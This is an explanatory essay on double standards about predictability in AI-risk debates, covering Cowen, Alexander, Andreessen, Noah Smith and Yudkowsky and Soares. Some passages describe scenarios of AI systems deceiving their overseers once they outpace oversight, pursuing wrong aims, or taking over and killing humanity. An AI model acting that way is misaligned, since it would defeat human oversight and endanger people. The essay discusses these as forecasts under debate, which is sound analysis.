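# Selective skepticism about predictability in arguments over AI risk

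## What selective skepticism about prediction is

Arguments about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe are largely arguments about forecasting, because they concern machines more capable than any yet built. One person says that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, and then predicts prosperity. Another says that nobody can foresee the actions of a superintelligence (an AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks), and then predicts human extinction. Critics have accused the economist Tyler Cowen of the first inconsistency, over an essay on AI risk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the second, over their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

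Selective skepticism means holding a forecast one dislikes to a standard of evidence that one does not apply to a forecast one accepts. It is a fault in how a person handles evidence, so an observer can detect it only by comparing how the person treats at least two forecasts. An accusation of selective skepticism can be mistaken, because two forecasts about the same technology may rest on very different evidence, which would justify treating them differently.

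### Basic terms

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone equally willing to bet on heads or tails has a credence of 0.5 in heads. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten probably would not qualify. P(doom) is an informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People often quote the figure without defining the catastrophe or giving a time limit, so one person's 10% may refer to extinction before 2050 and another's to any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects at any future date.

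A reference class is the set of past cases that forecasters compare with a new case to estimate how likely an outcome is. For example, an official who wants to know whether a new railway will run over budget might look at earlier railways. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. If 80 of 100 earlier railways ran over budget, the base rate is 80%.

Either AI causes an existential catastrophe by some stated date or it does not. There is no third possibility, so a person's credences in the two must add up to 1:

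P(catastrophe) + P(no catastrophe) = 1

The probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 1, so doubt that lowers one raises the other. If a pessimist loses faith in an argument and lowers their probability of catastrophe from 0.9 to 0.4, their probability of no catastrophe rises from 0.1 to 0.6. If an optimist goes from 99% to 90% sure of safety, the change may sound small, but their P(doom) rises tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. Ranges work the same way. A person who puts the probability of catastrophe between 5% and 40% puts the probability of no catastrophe between 60% and 95%, and widening the first range widens the second by the same amount.

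Two possibilities need not be equally likely, as with a lottery ticket that either wins or loses. "No catastrophe" is also a much broader outcome than prosperity, since it includes stagnation, disappointment, and disasters from which people recover. A person can therefore coherently become more doubtful of both extinction and prosperity by assigning more probability to the outcomes in between. But no one can coherently become less confident both that a catastrophe will happen and that it won't.

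### Four things "unpredictable" can mean

People who call the future of AI unpredictable may be making any of four claims, and the claims support different conclusions.

The mildest claim is that the evidence supports no precise number. A surgeon may be unable to say whether a patient's chance of dying in an operation is 4% or 9%, but still know that it is higher than the chance of dying at a dental check-up. In such cases one should give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence, instead of a single figure. A vague range doesn't imply that the probability is small, and acting as if it were zero assumes a precise number that the evidence doesn't support.

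Others mean that every detailed scenario is unlikely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With ten such steps, it falls to about 0.11. This applies both to scenarios of an AI takeover and to those in which AI cures the major diseases, governments share out the gains and workers find new jobs. But many different scenarios can have the same ending. An actuary cannot say how a particular man of ninety will die, but can be nearly certain from mortality tables that he will not live another thirty years. Anyone who claims to know how things end with AI, while admitting ignorance of the path, needs a comparable basis for that claim. The fact that each path is improbable does not provide such a basis or show that there is none.

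Another complaint is that forecasters have no proven skill at questions of this kind. If that is true, it is a reason to give their probabilities little weight, but not to believe the opposite of what they predict. A barometer stuck at "storm" is not evidence that tomorrow will be fine. The complaint also applies to more people than its proponents usually intend, since anyone who expects AI to go well is also making a forecast, and seldom has a better record.

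The remaining claim is that no forecast of this sort should guide coercive policy, such as a legal ban on training large AI models. Someone can hold this view with a P(doom) of 30%, much as a juror can think a defendant is probably guilty and still vote to acquit. The claim is about what governments may do and who carries the burden of proof (a rule about who must supply evidence, and what happens if nobody does), so it provides no evidence about whether the catastrophe will occur.

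Much confusion comes from arguing for one of these claims and then drawing a conclusion that depends on another. It is easy to show that nobody can justify a P(doom) of exactly 17%, but concluding from this that there is little to worry about, or that we are almost certainly finished, takes a separate argument, which people often leave out.

### The symmetry test

Readers can look for the double standard by stating the standard without naming a conclusion, applying it to both sides' forecasts, and seeing which forecasts meet it.

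Someone might dismiss a warning of extinction because nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. Stated neutrally, the standard is that no confident forecast about an unobserved kind of system should be accepted. That standard also rules out the forecast that superintelligence will make everyone rich. The speaker can give up both forecasts, or can relax the standard to allow indirect evidence, in which case the indirect evidence for extinction should be considered too. The same test applies to someone who dismisses a reassurance because people cannot know what a far smarter mind would do. This person's rule is that no confident forecast about the conduct of such a mind should be accepted, which seems to rule out the forecast that it would kill everyone. Defenders of that forecast may answer that they are predicting an outcome, not a plan. That may be a good answer, but the amended rule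 must then allow optimists to predict outcomes too, and the argument moves on to what supports each prediction.

A benign outcome and extinction need not fare equally under the test. Someone might trust forecasts only where there is a long record of similar cases, and argue that a benign outcome meets this standard, because earlier technologies mostly turned out well, while extinction does not. The standard itself is consistent, but whether earlier technologies are the right comparison is a serious question.

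A rule for judging forecasts can be selective even if its wording names no conclusion about AI risk. For example, "Distrust any forecast in which machines defeat their makers" could count only against one side's forecasts. A useful check is to ask whether the speaker would accept the same standard on an unrelated subject, such as pandemics or government debt.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who then wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, proposed much the same check in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). His main example is a version of Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher associated with the saying that one cannot step into the same river twice, who steals cattle. When a rancher catches him, he argues that nothing keeps its identity over time, so the cow is no longer the one the rancher bought. But when he deposits his takings in a bank, he expects the banker to return the money to the same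 man who deposited it. Alexander accepts that a person may apply a strict doctrine to everything and live with the consequences, or relax it for everyone, but he objects to applying it only when it is useful.

Alexander also imagines an official, the Science Czar, who reviews research on the minimum wage. When a team finds a benefit at the conventional level of statistical significance, the Czar asks for a stricter level. When the team meets it, the Czar objects that the study is only correlational. The team then persuades the world's governments to run randomized trials for a decade, and the Czar worries that researchers may have left contrary trials unpublished. Each objection is reasonable. Then another team reports a statistically insignificant trend the other way in six restaurants in Ohio, and the Czar declares the question settled. A reader could not find the fault by studying only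 the Czar's objections to the first team. Similarly, a criticism of a forecast of AI doom may be entirely sound, and any double standard will be in how the critic arrived at the alternative.

### When different treatment is justified

There are at least three good reasons for treating two forecasts differently.

The most obvious reason to trust one prediction and doubt another is that the evidence differs. An investor might trust an astronomer's date for the next solar eclipse but distrust a broker's forecast of next year's share prices, because astronomers have a tested theory and a long run of successes that brokers lack. This is not selective skepticism, since the investor could state that standard openly and apply it to both predictions.

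One forecast may also be more specific than the other. "A large earthquake will strike California within thirty years" needs less support than "a large earthquake will strike Los Angeles next March", because the second can only be true if the first is. Adding a condition to a claim can never make it more probable. A listener may fairly ask for more support for the claim that an AI will kill everyone with an engineered virus before 2035 than for the claim that AI will at some point do serious harm. A forecast of lasting, widely shared prosperity with no major accident along the way is also quite specific, though people notice this less often.

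Finally, an error in one direction may do more harm than an error in the other. A forager who thinks there is a 5% chance that a mushroom is deadly leaves it alone. If the loss from eating a poisonous one is L and the benefit from eating a good one is B, the forager should refuse whenever the probability of poison is above B/(B + L). If L is 99 times B, that threshold is 1%. The difference in stakes justifies this low threshold for refusing, but it doesn't change the probability that the mushroom is poisonous. The mushroom is still 95% likely to be harmless, and a forager who says "it is certainly poisonous" because the stakes are high is mistaken, even though leaving it alone is prudent.

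Two people may disagree because they have different standards of evidence, and this is not selective skepticism if each applies their own standard consistently. The forum post *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) describes a common clash in which the more worried side offers a chain of reasoning and the less worried side asks for experiments or proved theorems. Its author, who worked on the subject as a doctoral student, presents this as an impression from reading the literature. An engineer who asks for experiments before believing in catastrophe is not being selective just by asking. The same engineer would be selective if they accepted a forecast of abundance based on an economic model that nobody has tested on anything like advanced AI.

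### Experiments on double standards

Psychologists have studied double standards of this kind since the 1970s, mostly with political or personal topics. Lord, Ross and Lepper published the classic experiment in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm views, half in favor and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one in which the death penalty appeared to deter murder and one in which it did not. One study compared neighboring states, and the other compared murder rates before and after a change in the law. The experimenters varied among students which method supported deterrence. The students saw the results, then the methods along with criticisms of them, and rated each study on scales from −8 to 8.

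Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted than the other study (1.5 against −1.6) and more convincing. Opponents tended to favor the other study on both measures. Guess and Coppock (2020) later repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found a very similar pattern. The table gives the average ratings of how convincing each study was.

| Participants | Study supporting deterrence | Study opposing deterrence |
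|---|---|---|
| 1979, supporters of the death penalty (24) | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| 1979, opponents (24) | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Repeat, supporters (50) | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Repeat, opponents (68) | −1.5 | 0.7 |

The 1979 study is better known for another finding, polarization, which has held up badly. After seeing the same mixed evidence, supporters of the death penalty reported having moved 1.5 points further in favor of it and opponents 1.7 points further against, so the evidence seemed to have driven them apart. But these were the students' own reports of how much they had changed. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) again found substantial bias in how people assessed essays on controversial issues, and found polarization when people reported their own change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found polarization.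 *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) concluded that real polarization happens, but infrequently.

The 1979 design also lacked a control condition, since every student saw the same mixture of evidence. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2018), Guess and Coppock addressed this by randomly assigning people to see two studies that supported deterrence, two that contradicted it, two that were inconclusive, or some mixture. The experiment had 686 participants, according to the later *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty believed in deterrence about one point more strongly, on a seven-point scale, after two favorable studies than after two unfavorable ones. Support for the death penalty itself moved less, by about 0.7 of a point among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. Across this and two other experiments,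 on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. People seem to judge unwelcome evidence harshly but still shift somewhat towards it.

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how much evidence people want before they stop looking. In their first experiment, participants turned over cards with information about a student. According to Decision Science News, those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those hoping to find something nice to say kept going. In two further experiments, participants took what they believed was a medical test for an enzyme deficiency. Those who got the unwelcome result took longer to accept that the test was finished, were more likely to repeat it, and rated it as less accurate. Edwards and Smith (1996) trace the underlying idea, that people take arguments they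 like at face value and scrutinize the rest, to Lord and colleagues, among others.

None of these experiments involved forecasts about AI, so applying them there takes some extrapolation. But they give a reason not to expect the fault on only one side. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto and colleagues (2019) pooled studies in which liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information that favored one side or the other. The results were consistent with a similar degree of bias in both groups.

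Such results are also hard to interpret because people can rate contrary evidence harshly without being motivated to reject it. A physicist who hears of a perpetual motion machine is right to suspect the apparatus. Similarly, someone with strong independent grounds for thinking AI safe, or dangerous, may be right to look harder at an argument for the opposite view. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) treats it as an open question how researchers can tell whether a measured bias comes from motivation or from some other process. If psychologists cannot easily tell in a laboratory, a reader is unlikely to be able to tell from someone's blog posts.

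### Why a biased speaker may still be right

Motivated doubt can improve a person's reasoning. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, start from the idea that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of a claim they dislike. They tested this with a well-known logic puzzle in which people are shown four cards and must choose the ones that could disprove a rule of the form "if P, then Q". The right choices are the P card and the not-Q card. Most people overlook the not-Q card because they look for cases that fit the rule.

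Forty-four Cornell undergraduates filled out a questionnaire that sorted them into high or low "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. Each student then tested a rule that everyone with high lability died early, or the same rule about low lability. Of the students whose rule was about the other group, 10% chose the right cards, compared with 46% of those whose rule was about their own group. The rule threatened the students it applied to, so they looked for an exception, which is what the puzzle requires.

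Dislike of the idea of AI catastrophe may lead a person to a real flaw in the argument for it, and distrust of AI companies may lead a person to a real flaw in their reassurances. Bias matters a good deal when a speaker asks others to take a conclusion on trust. If an executive with shares in an AI company says only "I have looked into it and the risk is small", listeners should discount the statement. If the executive gives an argument, listeners have to examine it. The shares are a reason to examine it carefully, but they are not evidence that the risk is large. If bias were enough to refute a claim, biased people in both camps would refute both "AI will cause an existential catastrophe" and "AI will not", even though one of those statements is true.

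## From "no one can predict AI" to "it will probably go well"

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Tyler Cowen teaches economics at George Mason University and writes the blog Marginal Revolution, where he posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on March 27, 2023. He was responding to people who expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI about as capable as a human at mental work), to end in an existential catastrophe. Cowen declines to answer their arguments one by one, because he thinks nobody can see that far ahead. In numbered steps, his reasoning is roughly this:

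1. When printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea of the changes they would bring.
2. In general, nobody is good at predicting the medium- or long-term effects of a radical new technology, though people can make imperfect short-term forecasts.
3. AI is a radical new technology.
4. So the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, including existential catastrophe.
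5. Most living Americans have known only a period in which their country was dominant and technology changed slowly. That period is ending whatever anyone does about AI.
6. Holding back would therefore mean upheaval with perhaps nothing to show for it, while going ahead would mean upheaval with the benefits of AI.
7. So "we should take the plunge".

Steps 1 to 4 concern what people can know about AI, and steps 5 to 7 concern what they should do. Cowen (2023) also explains why he thinks clever people talk themselves into pessimism. Because it is easier to destroy than to create, he argues, people who imagine the future from scratch can easily describe destruction but struggle to see how everything would fit together, and they become gloomier the longer they argue. This is probably partly right as psychology. But Cowen treats the relative ease of destruction only as a source of bias, when,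 if real, it is also a reason to think a powerful new technology could be dangerous.

Cowen makes several forecasts of his own. He writes that "the good will considerably outweigh the bad", though he expects plenty of bad disruption. He predicts that the era of slow technological change will end, probably soon. He also doubts that countries could agree to slow AI down, since they cannot even revive the World Trade Organization.

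The first of these forecasts is the hardest to square with the rest of the essay. Whether the good outweighs the bad depends on the total of AI's medium- and long-term effects, which, according to step 2, nobody is good at predicting. Cowen's evidence for it comes from earlier technologies. He grants that the printing press gave the world the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and perhaps the wars of religion, but thinks anyone replaying history would still want it, and he says much the same of fire. This argument assumes that people can sometimes predict how things will turn out overall without predicting the path. Cowen gives no reason why people who expect a catastrophe can't do the same, if they have evidence of their own.

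The history of printing is also a better guide to some forecasts than to others. Nobody foresaw how printing would affect religion, science and politics over several centuries. But the claim that a certain kind of machine would behave dangerously is more like an engineer's warning that a certain reactor design will melt down. The engineer can give that warning without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. However, nobody has a tested theory of superintelligence like the one engineers have for reactors. That is a good reason to doubt forecasts of AI catastrophe, and a better one than the history of printing.

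### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten ("MR" is Marginal Revolution). The safe uncertainty fallacy is his name for inferring that things will be fine from the premise that nobody can tell what will happen. He says people used to make the same mistake about when advanced AI would arrive, taking their ignorance of the date as a reason to think it was far off.

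Alexander put the probability of human extinction from AI at 33%, so he thought survival about twice as likely as extinction. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) gives the range of his estimates as one in five to one in three. Alexander complained that Cowen had called the risk a "distant possibility" without saying whether that meant 33%, 1% or something in between, so the phrase sounded open-minded while implying that readers shouldn't worry.

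Alexander could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three reconstructions. He tested them on an imaginary case where astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was about to happen, but it would be strange to conclude that the ship was nothing to worry about.

In the first reconstruction, things very rarely kill off humanity, so the base rate is very low. Moving away from it would take strong arguments, and under such uncertainty nobody has any. This logic is valid. If the base rate were one in a thousand, and the arguments for catastrophe were ten times as likely to look convincing if it were coming than if it were not, the probability would still rise only to about 1%. But the base rate is hard to establish. Nobody has a record of alien starships or of machines smarter than people, and Alexander shows that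 different comparisons, such as past inventions or species displaced by smarter successors, give very different rates. Defending one comparison over another requires arguing about what AI is like, which Cowen had hoped to avoid.

The second reconstruction is that the future could go a hundred ways, and extinction is only one of them, so its probability is 1%. Alexander thinks Cowen meant this when he put AI risk on a par with other distant possibilities.

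The third is that anyone who cannot prove a scenario should treat its probability as zero. Alexander's example is from the start of the Covid pandemic. By his account, doctors found no studies of whether the virus could spread between people and announced that there was no evidence that it could. "No evidence" can mean that researchers looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Suppose a doctor gives human transmission a probability of 30%, and a study that would detect it nine times out of ten finds none. The doctor should then lower the probability to about 4%, but should leave it at 30% if nobody has done a study. Nobody has been able to run an experiment on a superintelligence, so the lack of direct evidence that one would be dangerous, or that one would be safe, mostly means that nobody has looked.

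### Why counting outcomes does not work

Alexander objects to the second reconstruction because the outcomes on such a list need not be equally likely or equally specific. For the starship, he lists six harmless outcomes (the aliens want to share technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus, or they are long dead) and one in which they kill everyone. The table shows how the apparent danger changes when someone gives every outcome the same probability and then rewrites the list.

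| List | Harmless entries | Deadly entries | Apparent chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven outcomes above | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| "Study us" split into 94 kinds of study | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| "Kill everyone" split into 7 methods | 6 | 7 | 54% |

Nobody has learned anything about the aliens between one row and the next. Someone who gives "study us" a probability of one in seven, and then thinks of 94 things the aliens might study, should divide that one-seventh among them, at about 0.15% each, and the probability of being killed should not change. Splitting an outcome into versions does not change its total probability, so a long list of possible futures is not evidence that any broad kind of future is unlikely.

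Pessimists can misuse the same trick. The economics blogger Noah Smith once listed six ways humanity could die out fairly quickly, among them nuclear war, bioweapons and extermination by robots. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* he adds a seventh, in which AI disables the software that runs farm machinery and people starve. If he had overlooked that danger before, he has some reason to worry more, but only in proportion to its likelihood, not because the list is longer.

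Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has the same problem. He writes that if you know nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%, and anyone who gives another figure must have a specific case for it. Although this seems reasonable for a single nonsense sentence, which there is no more reason to believe than to deny, it can produce probabilities that add up to an impossible total. If a bloxor must be exactly one of greeblic, morvid or tansic, someone equally ignorant of all three would have to give each 50%, for a total of 150%.

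The problem gets worse when one statement includes another. Suppose a person claims total uncertainty about whether AI will cause human extinction before 2050, and also about whether it will do so before 2150. Following the rule, they assign 50% to both. But extinction before 2150 includes extinction before 2050, so the two answers together imply that there is no chance of AI causing extinction between 2050 and 2150, even though the person meant to admit complete ignorance.

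The principle of indifference is the idea that one should give equal probability to possibilities one has no reason to distinguish. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which philosophers call the partition problem. If the possibilities are "extinction or not", the probability of extinction is 50%. If they are "extinction, prosperity or something in between", it is 33%, and listing more harmless futures can bring it as close to zero as one likes.

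Alexander himself doesn't use the rule to estimate AI risk. His own figure was 33%, which he says came from thinking about the question a lot, and his main point was that Cowen should have given readers a reason for calling the risk distant. That point doesn't depend on the 50% rule, since a low probability needs some evidence to support it. But 50% needs evidence too, and there is no special reason to start from it. Someone with no information at all might do better with a very wide imprecise credence than with any single number.

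### What can be said for Cowen

Alexander's summary of Cowen's conclusion, "it'll be fine", is not quite fair. Cowen expects large disruptions. He also supports work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), and says he has funded some through Emergent Ventures, his grant program. Alexander doesn't quote any of this. He also doesn't quote the sentence about the good outweighing the bad, which would have been his best evidence, or any of the argument that the period of calm is ending anyway.

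That last omission matters most, because it lets Cowen recommend going ahead without claiming that AI is safe. He imagines someone asking whether you would board a plane if you were radically uncertain that it could land, and answers, in effect, that everyone is taking off anyway. If so, the size of the risk from AI matters less than how much of it a country could avoid by holding back.

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if a country goes ahead with AI, and q the probability if it holds back, which isn't zero, because other countries might build the same systems, or a pandemic might strike that AI would have helped to stop. If L is the loss from a catastrophe and B is the expected benefit of going ahead, then going ahead is better when

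B > (p − q) × L

If L is 50 times B, going ahead is worthwhile when it adds less than two percentage points to the risk. With p at 10%, the country should go ahead if q is 9% but not if q is 4%. P(doom) is 10% in both cases if the country proceeds, so a person could accept a rather alarming figure and still agree with Cowen.

This is his strongest argument, but it depends on q being close to p, and Cowen supports that with forecasts. He expects other countries, above all China, to press on if America stops, and he expects no agreement to prevent it. He still held this view in 2026. The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page lists a March column of his whose summary says that the government may be tempted to put the brakes on AI, but that "our enemies won't". In August he told the publication's readers that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the technology. He may be right, and he can point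 to a poor record of international cooperation. But these are medium-term predictions about how governments will react to a radical technology, the kind that radical agnosticism was supposed to discourage.

"We cannot stand still" also does not imply "we should take the plunge". A country might still develop AI more slowly or require more testing first, and Cowen's argument works against these options only if they would reduce the danger very little or have serious drawbacks.

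A different defense is that Cowen was only attacking detailed stories, but he also applies the word "distant" to existential risk from AI in general. He makes fun of nine-part arguments built from concepts that first appeared on the forum LessWrong eleven years earlier. That same month, in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that worriers "lay out a chain of abstract reasoning" with one dubious assumption after another, and said his own view was not far from Pinker's. That is a fair objection to any one long story, but an existential catastrophe from AI could happen in many ways, and could be likely even if each of them is unlikely.

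### The demand for a model

In May 2023 Cowen discussed AI on EconTalk, a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023) relays the show's summary, which says he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce a risk that is "far from certain". On the podcast he said he had asked many well-informed people whether anyone had a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and as far as he could tell there wasn't one, after some twenty years of discussion. People worried about Covid or climate change had models whose assumptions others could inspect and test against data, and he invited the AI worriers to produce the same.

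This position differs somewhat from the one in Cowen's essay. If nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI, a model will not help, but asking for one implies that it might. The two positions are compatible if Cowen means that nobody has yet shown that they can predict these effects, and that a well-tested model would change his mind.

Some of the people who replied to Cowen pointed to Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR), a project that breaks the danger into steps: developers build an AI that can plan and act in the world, its aims turn out to be wrong, it does damage once deployed, and people cannot recover. Each step gets a probability given the ones before it. Others objected that this was not what an economist means by a model, because the probabilities come largely from expert judgment. Cowen presumably wanted a model that derives what happens from the incentives of AI companies,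 regulators and the AIs themselves.

One volunteer wrote a small simulation in which alignment improves at first and then collapses once the AIs become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. He thought it was too simple to be strong evidence, and reported that Cowen agreed. "The Economics of p(doom)", a later paper by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, is closer to the request. It sets out scenarios of existential risk and economic growth. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, the paper uses P(doom) to mean human extinction following the arrival of superintelligent AI.

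Building a formal model requires people to state their assumptions, which is an advantage. But the Covid models were useful largely because researchers could compare them with actual infections, and there are no observations of superintelligent machines to check a model against. Some questions also don't suit formal modeling. Governments have no trusted mathematical model of whether Iran's leaders will decide to build a nuclear weapon, but they still take the possibility seriously and use intelligence, war games and expert judgment to assess it.

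Stated neutrally, the standard is that a forecast about advanced AI deserves little weight unless it comes from an explicit model that someone has checked against data. The forecasts of doom fail this standard, and so does Cowen's forecast that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, which has no model behind it either. His essay also opens by saying that AI is ending the only period most of his readers have ever known, so he is predicting a break with the past. This makes it hard for him to argue that he only expects a long history of progress to continue and that the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts a break.

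### What Cowen says now

Cowen has also doubted AI catastrophe for reasons other than unpredictability. In an interview from early 2023, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he saw no evidence for the scenario, because AI "doesn't think" and could not act on the physical world as it would need to. That argument was about what the technology could do, and it has dated quickly now that AI agents write and run software largely on their own. In the same interview, he expected AI to be writing about half of all computer code within two years or so, which is the kind of short-term forecast his essay allows.

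By 2026 Cowen was making bolder predictions. Fortune (2026) reported him telling a conference that "AI will not bring mass unemployment", though it would change most jobs. According to a summary of one of his talks, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), human bottlenecks will keep AI from raising economic growth beyond about 2.5%, from about 2%. Economists have more evidence on these questions than anyone has on extinction, including long records of how slowly businesses adopt new tools, so Cowen can consistently be more confident about growth. But his predictions do suggest that he no longer takes step 2 of his argument very literally, if he ever did.

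Cowen has also moved from asking for models to asking people worried about AI to bet on their views. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he urges them to spend perhaps $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay off if the market falls sharply. He says few of them do, and suggests that deep down they sense that AI will have significant downsides but "really won't be that bad after all". He quotes the writer Tom Chivers, whose median expectation was an enormous boost to the economy, with a smaller chance that AI kills everyone. Chivers reasoned that betting against the market would lose money in the first case and be useless in the second. Cowen replies that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, would pass through a stage of great alarm in which people could cash in their options before anyone died.

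Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, sides with Chivers. He says that most of the investment advice he got from people worried about AI safety was optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that following it paid off well. These people believe that AI will become extremely powerful and that it might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. If that is right, the absence of put options is weak evidence of what they secretly think. Cowen's answer also depends on a prediction that investors would take fright well before a catastrophe, although in 2023 he told the pessimists that nobody could foresee the path to one.

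### Andreessen and Smith

Many people dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe without appealing to unpredictability, so they do not commit the safe uncertainty fallacy. Pinker is one of them, at least in the arguments that *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) replies to. Rightly or wrongly, he argues from how intelligence works, claiming that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

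Marc Andreessen, a founder of the venture capital firm a16z, is a less clear case, because *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) calls the people who fear extinction unscientific rather than calling the future unpredictable. He asks "What is the testable hypothesis?", "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says that mostly the only answer he gets is that he can't prove extinction won't happen.

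His own predictions are much less cautious. He predicts that every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient" and "infinitely compassionate", economic growth will accelerate dramatically, the arts will enter a golden age, and wars will kill far fewer people. The growth forecast could be tested if he gave dates and amounts, which he doesn't, but it is hard to imagine a test for infinite compassion. He is more definite about jobs, writing that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will", which a lasting collapse in employment would refute. If a serious forecast must say what would refute it, most of his optimistic predictions fail that standard, as do the pessimistic ones he rejects.

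Andreessen does offer evidence, citing the historical rise in jobs and wages and research linking human intelligence to better lives. This supports some of his economic forecasts, though it comes from a world in which people did the thinking. He also argues against extinction on separate grounds, saying that AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code, has no goals and is not alive. If that is correct, he doesn't need the demand for testability. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI as a mere program when he discusses its dangers but as having compassion and patience when he discusses its benefits. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought Andreessen had not given a rational answer to the people who do.

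In *My thoughts on AI safety* (December 2025), Noah Smith wrote that what a superintelligent AI would do seems, at first blush, "utterly unknowable". He compared people who ask about it to ants wondering, five million years ago, what humans would one day do to their anthills. He added that we can't really know what such an AI would want or be capable of. But he also said he was "not very afraid" that it would destroy humanity.

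Smith repeated his main reason a couple of months later on Noahpinion, where he explained why he expected a superintelligence to live peacefully alongside people. He thinks an AI advanced enough to control the physical world would understand that cooperation is a better long-term bet than genocide. Smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful, and he "sort of" expects the same of smarter AI.

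If nobody can know what a superintelligence would want, nobody can know that it would want peace. Smith could fairly reply that he was only describing a first impression, and that the human evidence, though weak, makes peace more likely. But then other evidence from human history counts too, including his own comparison of an AI takeover to what European settlers did to Native American civilization. He also says that an AI that ran its own mines, chip factories and robot plants could safely do without humanity. Such an AI would have little to gain from people, so it is unclear why it would still consider cooperation the better option.

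Smith has since become more worried, for reasons largely unrelated to this. In February 2026, Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, told readers that they would be sleeping next to a tiger for the rest of their lives. He later attributed some of the gloom to a bad mood, because his pet rabbit had been ill. But he also admitted that he had been wrong to argue in 2023 that language models could do little harm because they could only talk. He had not foreseen that they would soon write and run software by themselves. He now fears that a terrorist could get an AI to design a hundred deadly viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them. By September, Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, was arguing that skeptics needed to be "properly scared".

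## From "no one can predict a superintelligence" to "it would kill everyone"

### An impossible prediction and an easy one

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, and Nate Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. They give no date, and they want governments to stop anyone from building one. Their near-certainty is conditional on someone building it, whereas a P(doom) also accounts for the chance that no one does.

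*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes a passage from Yudkowsky and Soares's book that calls the preferences of a mature AI "practically impossible to predict". Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe human extinction by superhuman AI as an "easy call". It seems odd that they could know an AI's preferences will be fatal without knowing what those preferences will be.

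Still, both claims could be true. You cannot predict a stranger's four-digit PIN, but it is very unlikely to match yours. If people picked PINs at random, the chance of a match would be 1 in 10,000. But many people choose 1234, so if that is yours, the chance is much higher. To be confident that two PINs differ, you need to know something about how people choose them. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise need to know something about how training produces an AI's goals.

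### Hard calls and easy calls

The book's introduction is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" (Yudkowsky and Soares, *Resources for Introduction*). A hard call is a question about the future that nobody can answer reliably, such as what year a technology will arrive. An easy call is one that people can get right with enough background knowledge and careful reasoning.

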